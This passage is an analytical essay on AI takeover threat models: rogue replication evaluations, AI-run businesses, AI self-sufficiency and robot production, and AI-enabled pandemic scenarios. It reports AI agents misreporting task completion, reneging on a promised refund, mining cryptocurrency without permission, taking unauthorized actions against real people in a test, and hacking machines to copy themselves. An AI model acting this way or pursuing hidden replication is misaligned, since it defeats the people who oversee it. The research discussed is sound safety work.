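In late 2025 METR considered rogue replication again in its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It estimated the model's time horizon, which is how long a human expert takes on tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing, at about 2 hours and 40 minutes. METR projected that OpenAI's models might reach 13 hours and 25 minutes by April 2026 in a pessimistic case. It judged that even 20 hours would probably be too little for rogue replication, because agents usually did worse in practice than in tests and an agent hiding from police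 and fraud investigators would have to be unusually reliable. METR concluded that rogue replication was very unlikely in the next six months unless progress sped up sharply.

By June 2026 agents could complete some software projects that take experts weeks, if progress was easy to check. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarizes a study of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The study found that agents inside these companies could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. They could not hide a large one from an active company investigation, or keep it running if the company made shutting it down a high priority.

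A rogue deployment inside a company still runs on the company's machines, so it is not yet rogue replication, but the two require some of the same skills. A hidden business would need strategic judgement, stealth and the ability to anticipate an opponent, and METR found agents much weaker at these than at engineering. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which agents had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power, but it expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

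### What the replication tests measure

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has tried to measure the separate skills that replication requires. AISI's *RepliBench*, a set of tests published in 2025, covers four of them:

- obtaining a copy of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI
- installing a working copy on other computers
- obtaining money or computing power
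- keeping control of the new computers for a long time.

AISI divided these skills into 20 groups of tests, with 65 tasks in total. In one, the agent has to open an account with a simulated cloud company. In another, it has to install working copies of itself across a network, and AISI then checks whether a copy can do the same. AISI ran the tests in a closed environment and simulated outside services where possible.

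AISI tested seven leading models. The best one had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 task groups, and on the hardest versions of 9. A model that succeeded in only 7 percent of its attempts would meet this standard. Such a low bar makes sense for researchers looking for early signs of danger, but an AI operating in secret might not get ten attempts, because a failed one could alert somebody.

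The models were good at using cloud companies' websites and handling cryptocurrency, and they sometimes persuaded simulated people to give them money. They failed completely on the identity check, a simplified version of the checks banks use to verify customers' identities. AISI concluded that the models would struggle to use the traditional financial system without human helpers. It expected later models to do much better on this test, so the failure should not count as evidence of a permanent barrier.

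The scores may understate what the models could have done, because some failures had little to do with ability. In some runs a model claimed to have finished a task without doing anything, and in others it noticed that the situation was simulated and refused to continue.

Later results were higher. AISI's first *Frontier AI Trends Report* gave figures for 11 of the 20 groups. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 percent of the time, and by summer 2025 two models had passed 60 percent. The models were still best at the early stages, obtaining money and computing power, and struggled to install copies and keep control of the machines. In reality, an agent would have to complete the stages in order without anyone noticing. If it had a 60 percent chance of completing each of four stages and could not retry, it would complete all four only 13 percent of the time.

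AISI thought current models were unlikely to replicate successfully in real conditions. In *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, it says that even a perfect score on RepliBench would not show that a model could replicate in reality, or that it would try to without being told to. Low scores are more informative, since an AI that cannot do the separate tasks probably cannot replicate.

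In May 2026 Palisade Research, an American group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, reported a test in which AI agents broke into computers, installed working copies of themselves and used the copies to attack further machines. Within a year the success rate had risen from 6 to 81 percent for Anthropic's best models and from 0 to 33 percent for OpenAI's, according to Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*. Euronews' *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines* (2026) reports the researchers' warning that shutting down one infected computer would not be enough if working copies already existed elsewhere.

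The researchers told the agents to replicate and made the target computers easy to break into. Experts told Live Science that a large model takes up hundreds of gigabytes, so moving it around a monitored network would probably attract attention. One thought the most powerful models needed too much hardware to spread this way at all. The test shows that an agent can get a copy running on a poorly defended machine, but the copy did not have to pay for the machine or keep it for months.

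Other researchers have studied whether agents copy themselves without being asked. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025) gives agents ordinary work, such as keeping an online service running under changing demand, and records whether they create copies. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) adds an automatic process that keeps shutting down the agent's services to save resources. An agent that makes extra copies under these conditions may only be doing its job badly, which could still cause trouble but is very different from wanting independence and planning for it.

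*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) rated the evidence on eight properties that might lead to a loss of control. It gave autonomous replication its lowest rating, "speculative", because the two studies it assessed pointed in opposite directions. The rating describes the quality of the evidence, not the likelihood of replication, and covers only systems available up to mid-2025. The paper notes that realistic evidence may never be available for the most dangerous abilities, because a responsible researcher cannot release an AI onto the internet to see whether it survives.

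In 2026, agents in a cybersecurity test at AISI took 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations, in 10 of 122 runs. Staff contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. Separate agents also appeared to collaborate, according to DataCentreNews UK.

### AIs in business

Once a copy is running, it has to earn enough to cover its costs. In spring 2025 Anthropic let its model Claude manage a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. Claude found suppliers and dealt with customers, but it sold goods below cost, let staff talk it into discounts and ended with less money than it started with. With newer models and better tools, the shop later made a profit in most weeks. Claude still made odd mistakes, such as offering someone work as a security guard for less than California's minimum wage.

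METR similarly observed in late 2025 that agents able to solve difficult programming problems still made catastrophic mistakes when stocking a vending machine or organizing a simple party. Programming problems usually have definite solutions that the agent can test, whereas running a shop involves customers who lie, suppliers who deliver late and mistakes that show up only weeks later.

AIs have done better at running simulated businesses. In a February 2026 test by Andon Labs, which had helped run Anthropic's shop, Claude Opus 4.6 turned $500 into about $8,000 on average over a simulated year of running a vending machine. In one run, it promised a customer a refund and then decided not to pay. Simulated customers can't complain to a bank or go to court, so some tactics that work in the test might fail in a real market.

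Agents have also begun to hire people. In 2026 Andon Labs put an AI in charge of a shop in San Francisco, and the AI recruited staff. Andon Labs signed the lease and is the staff's legal employer. The same year a website called RentAHuman began letting AI agents hire people for errands and other physical tasks. Many of its early jobs seem to have been publicity stunts, and a person was usually behind the agent that posted them.

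An agent that pays all its own costs is harder to find. Anthropic's shop did not have to find premises or pay to train Claude. Early in 2026, cryptocurrency developers released agents that were supposed to earn enough to pay for their own servers or stop running, but it is unclear how many cover their costs without gifts or speculation. An experimental agent from researchers linked to the Chinese company Alibaba mined cryptocurrency without permission, according to Live Science. Mining is an easy way to make money when somebody else pays for the computers and electricity, but an independent AI would have to pay for both itself.

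### Would a large operation give itself away?

A few copies on rented servers would be hard to find but would pose little threat to humanity. To become a threat, they would have to grow, which would make them easier to find. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, can do about 10¹⁵ calculations a second at best, enough for ten copies by Karnofsky's figures. A million copies would need at least 100,000 of these chips, which would draw about 70 megawatts, roughly as much as 50,000 American homes. Newer chips would need less power, but real systems never run at their theoretical best. Several hundred million copies would need tens of millions of chips.

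An operation of this size has to buy scarce hardware or rent it from companies that know how much each customer uses. If those companies closed its accounts, it would lose its income along with its workers, which are AI copies running on the rented hardware. METR found that agents could start a small rogue deployment but not protect a large one, which fits this objection well. However, METR studied agents inside AI companies, where investigators own the machines and can search them at will.

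Karnofsky replies that the AIs could spread out over many sites, including some where they secretly used other people's hardware, and that much of their property would officially belong to humans. Bitcoin mining offers some support for this. After China banned it in 2021, the country's estimated share of the world's mining fell to zero in the University of Cambridge's index, but within months it was back at about a fifth. Many operators had apparently kept mining in secret, despite the large amount of electricity it uses and the government's unusually strong powers of surveillance.

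The comparison is imperfect because mining machines can work almost independently of each other, while a large AI model needs several powerful chips close together. A single server with eight such chips is enough for many models, so an operation that only runs copies could spread out quite well. Training a better model is harder to spread out, because thousands of chips have to exchange data constantly, which is much easier in one place. A dispersed group of AIs might therefore survive for a long time but fall behind the legal AIs that companies kept improving. China also had less reason to hunt down every miner than governments would have to hunt down AIs that threatened humanity.

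When a company legally owns the data centre an AI uses, investigators may know exactly where the data centre is and how much electricity it uses, and still see only a profitable software company with human directors. To act, they need some reason to suspect that the directors are taking orders from an AI. Tax authorities and police already find it hard to discover who really controls a company when its owners want to hide.

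But the human allies who make the property look normal are also a weakness. Any of them could go to the police or keep the money. A growing operation needs more allies, and it cannot keep them all ignorant, because somebody has to explain the company to banks and inspectors.

The objection seems stronger than the reply while independent AIs are unusual and rogue agents are poor at deception, as they were in early 2026. The reply would be stronger if AIs did much of the work of ordinary companies. Investigators would then see many AIs earning money, renting servers and instructing people, nearly all with permission. A rogue operation would look much like the authorized ones, and shutting down AIs indiscriminately would damage the whole economy. The best chance of stopping a rogue operation may therefore come early, before it is large enough to look alarming.

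### Courts, banks, power and labour

Even an unnoticed AI operation would depend on human institutions. Its property would be safe only while courts and police protected the people who held that property. In 2024 a chatbot called Truth Terminal received $50,000 in Bitcoin from the investor Marc Andreessen, and it later became associated with a cryptocurrency worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Its creator, Andy Ayrey, looked after its money, and the chatbot could not have sued him if he had decided to keep it.

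The legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued that American law might allow an AI to control a limited liability company that has no human members. Other scholars doubt that courts would accept this. Even if they did, the company would exist only because a state had registered it, and the state could dissolve it.

AIs may reach the financial system more easily than the identity-check results suggest. AISI reports that people already entrust agents with tasks such as transferring valuable assets. Such an agent does not need to pass an identity check, because the account's owner has already passed one. But the account remains in the owner's name, and the bank can freeze it. Cryptocurrency avoids some of these controls, though an AI will usually have to exchange cryptocurrency for ordinary money to pay an electricity bill.

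An AI economy would also need power companies, chip makers and technicians. Servers fail, cooling systems need repair, and new chips come from a few factories with long supply chains. Software can order the parts, but a person still has to install most of them, just as people stock the shelves in Anthropic's shop.

This dependence gives people power over the AIs only if they know what they are supplying. They have less power if each supplier is easy to replace. An AI does not need one particular bank or landlord, and a company that loses its licence in one country can apply in another. Many suppliers would have to refuse a large operation at about the same time to cut it off, and a single country that welcomed its money could be enough to keep it going.

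By Kokotajlo's test, an AI business that rents its servers and buys its electricity from human companies has not made a lasting conquest while those companies could still find out and cut it off. It might still become rich and influential, but it could not risk a war with the people who repair its power lines. To do without them, it would need machines that could do their work and factories to build more of those machines.

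## How much of the physical economy would AIs need before they could do without people?

If everyone died tomorrow, today's AIs would probably stop running within days or weeks, once power stations ran out of fuel or broke down with nobody to repair them. To keep running without people, AIs would need machines that could operate and rebuild almost the entire supply chain, from quartz mines to working data centres.

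Researchers disagree by decades about when AIs might be able to do without people. The number of people AIs need until then may matter as much as the date. An AI that needs a few thousand workers could perhaps pay or threaten them directly, but it could hardly organize tens of millions without governments and markets.

### What self-sufficient AIs would have to keep running

*Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026) describes a population of AIs with enough physical infrastructure to keep copying themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died. Cotra proposed this milestone because it is more concrete than "artificial general intelligence", and because AIs that killed everyone before reaching it would soon stop working.

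Ability alone does not meet the definition. An AI might know how to run a power station, but if people still ran all the power stations, it would have to build and install robots before the grid failed.

Electricity is the most urgent need. Power stations need fuel, transformers fail, and trees fall on power lines. Solar panels need less attention and can last for decades, so AIs with a modest number of chips might run on them for a long time. Data centres also need working pumps and fans to keep the chips cool.

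Chips also fail. If a tenth of them failed each year, half would be left after six and a half years. Making new ones takes silicon wafers, which start as very pure quartz from a few specialized mines, and lithography machines, which use light to print circuits on the wafers. Only ASML, a Dutch company, supplies the machines that print the finest circuits, and each has more than 100,000 parts. AIs would have to make those parts or find another way to print chips. They would also need ships and lorries to move materials, and robots to do the work people do now. The robots contain chips, motors and metals, so they depend on the same mines and factories they would have to run.

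Cotra notes that AIs could at first multiply without new hardware by making their software more efficient. Once those gains ran out, the AIs would need more chips and power. Over longer periods, they would have to find substitutes for scarce materials and prepare for rare dangers such as geomagnetic storms, which can damage power grids.

AIs might need much less of the physical economy just to survive. People design supply chains to make things cheaply in huge quantities, but AIs without customers could accept slower methods. For example, they might draw circuits with a beam of electrons, which takes far longer than printing them with light but needs a simpler machine. They could also scavenge parts from what people left behind. But nobody has shown that a small group of robots could rebuild an industrial base this way before wearing out.

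### From adequacy to supremacy

Cotra expects a period in which robots do most of the work but nobody can tell whether AIs are self-sufficient, because it is unclear how easily robots could replace the few people left. In another post in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, she describes three thresholds that an industry could cross on the way to self-sufficiency.

In farming, no industry-wide threshold for doing without people is in sight. Yields would probably fall by well over 90 percent without modern machinery, but farms would produce nothing if all the farmers vanished, because the machinery doesn't run by itself.

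An industry reaches *adequacy* when its machines could produce something without any people, however slowly. It reaches *parity* when losing the AIs would slow it down more than losing the people would. At *supremacy*, output would rise if the people left, because working with them reduces output by more than they add. Chess is already like this, since a human partner adds nothing to a computer's play.

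Cotra applies these thresholds to AI production, meaning everything that goes into making and running AIs, from power plants to the companies that equip chip factories. Adequacy here would not quite amount to self-sufficiency, because AIs would also have to replace what they depend on at least as fast as it fails. If an automated supply chain made 1,000 chips a year while 10,000 wore out, it would be adequate by Cotra's definition, but the AIs would still dwindle.

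At parity, AIs could probably survive without people but would lose a good deal of output by removing them, so even an AI that didn't care about human life would have a practical reason to wait. That reason would be gone at supremacy. Cotra thinks that by then every country would rely on a fully automated military, and that AIs could easily take over the world if they wanted to.

She expects AI research to cross the thresholds before AI production does. In her view, AIs could reach adequacy in research within a couple of years, parity a couple of years later and supremacy within another year. These AIs would learn physical skills from far less data than today's systems need, so automating production would mainly require building enough robots and putting AIs in charge of them.

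### Tens of millions of people, or a few thousand

Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has written about self-driving cars and delivery robots, thinks this is far too optimistic about the physical world. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a 2026 debate in the magazine *Asterisk*, he and Cotra disagreed about nearly every date, but he did not object when Cotra guessed that tens of millions of people now sustain the world's AIs. Cotra wants someone to map the whole supply chain, count the people in it and track how the number changes.

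An AI that depends on tens of millions of people in dozens of countries needs them to turn up for work, get paid and eat, much as Spain needed the local chiefs in central Mexico. A few thousand people is the staff of one large factory. Cotra points out that once an AI needs so few, a small group of coerced people or willing defectors could be enough for a takeover.

These people would not need much expertise, because they could wear cameras and earpieces while an AI told them what to do. Lee thinks this might be technically possible a decade or more before robots could do everything, though he hopes nobody would put up with it.

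Lee does not believe that a few thousand people would be enough. Even if machines did 99 percent of the work at a mine in Chile, somebody would have to be there to do the rest, and other people would have to climb telephone poles and crawl under buildings to connect cables. He thinks such jobs around the world would require millions of people or more.

This is a good argument about sustaining a global economy like today's, but it applies less well to an AI that could stockpile copper before losing access to the mine, or make do with fewer materials. The minimum number of people depends on how many copies the AI wants to run and for how long, and no estimate yet accounts for this.

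### Why the forecasts differ by decades

In January 2026 Cotra wrote that a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and more likely than not would within ten. Lee puts the chance of one within twenty years at less than 10 percent. His median forecast is fifty years, and he sees a 10 or 20 percent chance that it will never happen.

One disagreement is over whether robots' bodies are good enough. Cotra thinks humanoid robots are not very useful yet mainly because the software controlling them is poor. Lee thinks the bodies are inadequate too, especially the hands. A human hand has many touch sensors and can apply just enough force to pick up something fragile, which is much harder for a robot than dancing.

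Some old evidence supports Cotra. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, points out that people have handled radioactive material with remote-controlled machines since the late 1940s, and have since used such machines to build underwater structures and perform surgery. Some amputees farm and weld with a split hook that has no sense of touch. A crude hand can evidently do skilled work if its controller is skilled enough. Lee himself accepts that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most jobs, perhaps after people had fitted other machines with bigger knobs.

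Reliability may be the harder problem. Human technicians maintained the remote-controlled machines. A human body can work for decades and heals when cut, while a robot might have to go back to the factory after a week because an elbow motor has worn out.

Lee's favourite example is Starship, a company whose small delivery robots he saw carrying lunches around a university campus. The robots were boxes on wheels that travelled at four miles an hour, and they seemed ready to spread everywhere. Six years later the company had grown a great deal, but its robots were still uncommon. Lee suspects that repairs, human labour and thin profit margins slowed its expansion.

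Lee also expects companies to stop short of full automation. A robot bolted to the factory floor can often do most of a job more cheaply than a humanoid, as long as a person brings it parts and fixes it when it breaks. He thinks firms will automate 95 or 99 percent of many jobs in this way and hire people for the rest.

Chip factories would be another difficulty, because much of what their workers know is not in any textbook. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but the machines and manuals remained, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, began building its first plant in Arizona in 2021 and reached mass production only in late 2024, even though it could bring in specialists from Taiwan.

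Cotra answers that companies will train AIs on this knowledge because it is valuable, and that AIs may become good enough at learning to recover what is missing by trial and error. Both are plausible, but trial and error is slow when each experiment is a batch of chips that takes months to produce.

Lee is not sure that replacing factory workers would be very profitable, since a factory might not run much faster without them. Cotra and the interviewer, Clara Collier, reply that the profit would come from building more factories. Demand for AI chips already strains TSMC, and the United States lacks trained staff.

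That reply seems right for chip factories but weaker for the thousands of obscure suppliers behind them. A firm gains little by replacing its last few workers, but an AI could not do without people until all of them were replaced. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to solve this problem, because a machine that can learn almost any physical task would make the last few jobs cheap to automate. Her forecast looks reasonable if such robots arrive soon, but if companies keep combining specialized machines with human helpers, people will remain necessary for much longer, even in an economy full of robots.

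### Counting robots

Once a good prototype exists, Lee thinks it would take ten to twenty years to produce 100 million or a billion affordable, easily repaired robots. Simple arithmetic gives similar figures. If factories make 10,000 humanoids in the first year and double their output every year, the total made by the end of the nth year after that is

10,000 × (2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1)

The total passes 100 million thirteen years after the first year and a billion after sixteen.

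But many of those robots may no longer work. The table shows how many would still be running in the thirteenth year, when factories would make 82 million, and how many new ones would be needed each year to keep 100 million working.

| Working life | Still running in year 13 | Yearly output needed to keep 100 million at work |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 164 million | 10 million |
| 1 year | 82 million | 100 million |
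| 1 month | 7 million | 1.2 billion |
| 1 week | 1.6 million | 5.2 billion |

If robots lasted only one year, the first 100 million working robots would arrive just a year later, because half of all the robots ever made are new while output is doubling. If they lasted only a week, the delay would be six years, and by then the factories would have to make more than five billion robots a year. Repairs would help, but other robots would have to do them.

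The starting figure of 10,000 is already out of date. The research firm Counterpoint counted more than 38,000 humanoid robots shipped in the first nine months of 2026 (IT之家, *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力*, 2026), and had earlier forecast more than 50,000 for the full year (The Standard, *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1, led by Agibot*, 2026). If output doubles every year from 50,000 in 2026, the cumulative total will pass 100 million in 2036 and a billion in 2040.

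Another research firm, Smart Analytics Global, forecasts slower growth, with about 60,000 shipments in 2026 and half a million by 2030, according to WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026). Annual doubling would give nearly twice as many by then. Counterpoint's figures also include robots on wheels, which the Chinese manufacturer Unitree says should not count as humanoids.

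Most of these machines do little that would help an AI survive. According to Counterpoint's breakdown for the first half of the year, reported in El Diario Web's *Se triplicaron los envíos de robots humanoides en un año* (2026), about a third of the robots went into entertainment, 27 percent into research and producing training data, and fewer than one in five into manufacturing or logistics. Smart Analytics Global puts "industrial and commercial" uses at more than 70 percent, perhaps because it defines them more broadly.

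Lee said a rapid increase in humanoid robots, even mediocre ones, would be a sign that he was wrong. Shipments roughly tripled in a year, which counts somewhat against him. But the fact that a robot can greet visitors at a theme park is weak evidence that robots can repair a power station. IEEE Spectrum's *Reality Is Ruining the Humanoid Robot Hype* quotes Melonee Wise, a former Agility Robotics executive, who doubted that anyone had found a use for several thousand humanoids in one facility.

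If robots became really useful, demand would no longer limit production, but parts and factories still would. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a report for the research institute Epoch AI, examines what would happen if demand suddenly surged at the end of 2027. New factories would take six to nine months to build in China and two years or more in most Western countries. The scarcest parts would be precision reducers, gears that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into slow, strong movement. The world makes enough reducers for about 500,000 humanoids a year, and robots with very dexterous hands could each need three times as many.

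Denain and Rivière conclude that factories could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. They assume people run the expansion and robots do not yet build many other robots. At the higher rate, tens of millions of humanoids could exist by the mid-2030s. The supply of robots is therefore not a decisive objection to Cotra's ten-year forecast, provided they last and can do the work.

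### When machines build more machines

Growth could be much faster once robots worked in the factories that make robots. In *The Industrial Explosion*, a self-described rough note from the research group Forethought, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) expect this acceleration to come in three phases.

In the first phase, AIs direct human workers, perhaps through cameras and microphones, and plan production better than human managers do. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that individual workers could become twice as productive and firms three times as productive, while the number of manual workers doubles as AIs take over office jobs. Together, these changes would raise physical output about tenfold. Robots then replace the workers, and automated factories make more robots and factories. Eventually, tiny machines build things at the scale of atoms.

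Davidson and Hadshar estimate that the robot population would at first double in about a year. In one of their calculations, a robot that worked day and night and matched a very productive labourer could do about $240,000 worth of work a year. If it cost $100,000 to make, it would pay for itself in five months. They lengthen this payback time because new factories are expensive, especially when built quickly, then shorten it because AIs would do the design and management cheaply.

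The doubling time would fall as robots became cheaper to make. Davidson and Hadshar think the robot population would double between one and five times before the doubling time halved. If each halving took three doublings, the first three doublings would take three years, the next three a year and a half, and the next three nine months. The population would grow 512-fold in just over five years. They suggest the population might eventually double in days or weeks, as populations of fruit flies and rats can.

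Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, makes a more careful estimate of the early growth rate. He uses official data on what about 400 American industries bought from each other in 2017 and how much equipment they held. A made-up economy with one product, machines, shows how the method works. Let *a* be the share of output that production uses up, *d* the share that replaces worn-out machines, and *k* the dollars' worth of machines needed for each dollar of yearly output. If the economy reinvests everything else, it grows at a rate of

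g = (1 − a − d) ÷ k

When *a* is 0.5, *d* is 0.1 and *k* is 0.6, the rate is 0.67 a year, and output doubles in about a year.

Binder's series *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) does the equivalent calculation for all industries at once. With factories running around the clock, and allowing for construction delays and more expensive mining and energy, output would double about every 1.2 years, or every 2.2 years if a good part of the output went to consumption. Growth would start more slowly because today's economy makes too few machines. The second part of the series estimates that energy production would take about four years to double for the first time.

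These calculations assume that machines can already do all the work, which Lee doubts. They also average over whole industries, so Binder's figures would not show if an economy had plenty of "machinery" but could not make a particular lithography machine.

The estimates could also be wrong if robots wear out too quickly. Binder thinks a $30,000 robot could pay for itself in six weeks, but a robot that lasts only a week never would, no matter how many its factory could make.

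The economists Jones and Tonetti model an economy with "weak links", in which every task is essential and even unlimited output of some tasks leaves total output finite. In this model, the few jobs that machines cannot do would limit the whole economy. Binder replies that if people still had to do one task in twenty, workers freed from the other nineteen could do it, and production could grow twentyfold before labour ran short. This may well answer the objection about growth, but an economy twenty times larger that still needed people for one task in twenty would stop if they all died or refused to work. An industrial explosion could therefore happen long before AIs became self-sufficient.

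Others ask who would buy all this output, since people can only use so many cars. But an AI expanding its own infrastructure would not need human customers. Binder also doubts that regulation would hold everywhere, because any country that allowed the robots would soon become vastly richer.

His argument is about factories that people want and pay for. A hidden operation would grow more slowly, since it would have to conceal its mines and power plants as well as its servers. AIs may be more likely to become self-sufficient because companies openly automate the supply chain for profit than because a rogue AI secretly builds its own.

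### Machines that would not need factories

Some writers think AIs could skip most of this industrial build-up. In the 1980s the engineer Eric Drexler popularized the idea of molecular manufacturing, in which tiny machines assemble products by placing molecules precisely. Some of these machines could copy themselves.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom included this technology in a takeover scenario in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. An AI far more intelligent than people prepares in secret and acts openly only when people can no longer stop it, for example after self-replicating machines have spread around the world. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to warn about AI takeover, has argued that such an AI could order custom-made proteins from commercial laboratories and persuade somebody to combine them. The proteins would form simple machines that built better ones, which could multiply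 using sunlight and common elements.

An AI that succeeded would need little of the existing economy. It could do without mines, humanoid robots and perhaps even conventional chips, and people might not notice its machines until there were many of them.

Something like this is physically possible, since bacteria can copy themselves within hours from abundant materials. But molecular machines might not be able to build whatever an AI wanted. The chemist Richard Smalley argued against Drexler that mechanical "fingers" would be too big and too sticky to place atoms one at a time. Drexler replied that his designs did not use such fingers and that cells already build complex molecules with molecular machines. Smalley answered that the cell's machines work in water, which rules out many of the materials that modern industry uses.

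A reader commenting on *The Industrial Explosion* proposes breeding organisms that multiply as fast as fruit flies and then merge into larger biological robots, which could build ordinary mines and factories without relying on global supply chains.

Lee compares the problem to flight. Engineers have built aircraft that outperform birds in many ways, but they are nowhere near building a machine that flies as efficiently as a bird and can land on a branch. He accepts that a sufficiently intelligent AI would probably find a way to make self-sustaining machines, but he thinks doing so might require an entirely different kind of technology that would take decades to develop. Cotra is unwilling to give the quick route a very low probability.

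How much of the physical economy AIs would need depends heavily on how many experiments they could replace with calculation. AI can now predict many protein shapes that used to take months of laboratory work to determine. But the systems that do this learned from well over 100,000 structures that scientists had measured over several decades, and nobody has comparable data on self-replicating machines.

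Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) argues that people have thought a lot about how capable AIs might become but very little about how difficult particular technologies are. It calls the comparison with fruit flies weak evidence on its own. It recommends choosing a technology, specifying how many AIs would work on it and how fast, and then estimating how long they would take. Until somebody does this for molecular manufacturing, confident forecasts in either direction have little support.

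### Keeping, copying or seizing the chip plants

Without such a shortcut, an AI could outlast people only if it kept today's few advanced chip plants running, took them over or built its own.

The easiest way for an AI to get chips would be to buy them while human engineers kept working. But it could not then kill those engineers or let their societies collapse without losing its supply.

An AI that copied the chip plants would no longer depend on their engineers, but it would still need lithography machines or a substitute, as well as the unwritten knowledge that Lee describes. Making older, less efficient chips would be easier, but the AI would then need more of them and more electricity.

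Seizing the plants by force would achieve little today, because the equipment would soon stop working without staff and suppliers. To keep the plants running, the AI would have to make thousands of people in several countries keep working. That would be institutional capture, and it would probably require governments' help.

If companies replaced most of the staff at chip plants with robots run by AIs, whoever controlled the software would largely control the plants. An AI could then take over the supply of chips without commanding many people. This would also apply to power stations and mines automated in the same way.

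## Could an AI remove people by biological means without first taking power?

An engineered pathogen could spread without anyone following orders, as the colonial epidemics did. An AI that released one might therefore kill people in every country without controlling any of those countries.

Starting a pandemic would probably take less political power than any other part of such a plan. To kill everyone, the AI would also have to reach people who had isolated themselves, and it would have to keep itself running while power stations and chip factories lost their staff.

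### What a biological attack would require

A pathogen copies itself inside the people it infects, so a small group could do damage far out of proportion to its size without holding public office.

The group would still need a laboratory, materials and somebody to do the work. An AI has no hands, so it would have to hire or deceive people, buy services from commercial laboratories, or control capable robots. It could do much of this without capturing any institution, but any supplier or employee might ask questions, and governments can require suppliers to do so. In late 2026 the United States imposed new rules on ordering synthetic DNA, which drew "tempered praise" from biosecurity experts, according to Homeland Security News Wire.

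Early discovery would be worse for this AI than for one running a hidden business, because a government that uncovered a planned attack would have a strong reason to hunt down the AI and warn everyone else.

### RAND's search for an extinction scenario

The most detailed public study of this route is *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon, published by RAND, an American research organization. The researchers began with the sceptical hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely scattered.

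Vermeer explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that they then tried to prove themselves wrong by working out how an AI might use nuclear war, pathogens or climate change to kill everyone. They asked only whether an AI could succeed, not whether it would try, and they did not count a catastrophe that left survivors.

The RAND researchers found no plausible way for an AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. They thought extreme global warming could do it if someone secretly made enough of certain industrial gases. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the report could neither determine whether a pandemic was a likely extinction risk nor rule it out. Vermeer's article goes a little further, calling pandemics a plausible extinction threat.

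Even an extraordinarily deadly disease would leave many people alive. If a pathogen infected all eight billion people and killed 99.99 percent of them, the number of survivors would be

8,000,000,000 × (1 − 0.9999) = 800,000

Vermeer thinks a few thousand people could eventually rebuild the human population. The 800,000 survivors would be thinly spread, with about a hundred in a city of a million and one in a town of ten thousand, but many could find each other.

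This calculation assumes that the disease reaches everyone. If it infects a share *a* of a population of N people and kills a share *f* of those infected, the number of survivors is

N × (1 − a × f)

If one person in a hundred escaped infection, about 81 million people would survive, a hundred times as many as before, and nearly all of them would never have been infected. This is why RAND treats isolated communities as the main obstacle. Some people already live far from everyone else, and many others would isolate themselves once they understood what was happening. An AI that wanted everyone dead would have to find these communities and attack them by other means, in something like a war, after most transport and communications had failed.

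Vermeer and his colleagues concluded that an AI would need four things to cause extinction by any of the three means:

- the objective of causing human extinction
- control of the physical systems that create the threat
- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing
- the ability to keep going without people to maintain it.

None of these requires controlling a government, but the fourth is close to the self-sufficiency that Cotra and Lee disagree about. According to The Sociable's account of the RAND report, the infrastructure AI depends on "would almost certainly shut down" once enough people had died.

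The study has limits that make its scepticism less reassuring. Its hypothesis could stand even if the danger were considerable, because the word "conclusively" sets a very high bar. The study covers three familiar threats, and an AI much more capable than people might find a fourth. It also accepts that an attacker could combine several methods, and that survivors of one catastrophe would be more vulnerable to the next.

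### The reply that an AI in control could take its time

The Existential Risk Observatory argued that RAND had set the AI an unnecessarily hard task, because people who seize power seldom kill everyone who might resist. For example, the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940 killed about 1,150 people, after which the Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered.

By this argument, an AI would need only enough force to make resistance seem hopeless. If it then wanted people gone, it could use any method and take as long as it liked. Isolated communities would not be much of an obstacle to an AI that had centuries to find them.

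This is a good objection to measuring the danger from AI by the difficulty of sudden extinction. But it assumes that the AI has already taken power, since control is what gives it unlimited time. The surrender after Rotterdam also depended on the German army having already invaded and on the Dutch commander-in-chief having the authority to order his soldiers to stop fighting. An AI that forced a similar surrender by threatening disease would then rule through the institutions that had surrendered, which would be institutional capture.

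### Evidence that AI helps human attackers

Most research on AI and biological weapons is about whether AI could help a person who already wants to cause harm. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the best test of this in a real laboratory. In the trial, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked for eight weeks in the summer of 2025 on five tasks that together modelled much of the work of producing a virus.

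The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading AI models of the time, with the models' safety filters switched off. The other 76 could use only the internet. Neither group received instructions for the tasks, and the staff who assessed the results did not know who had used AI.

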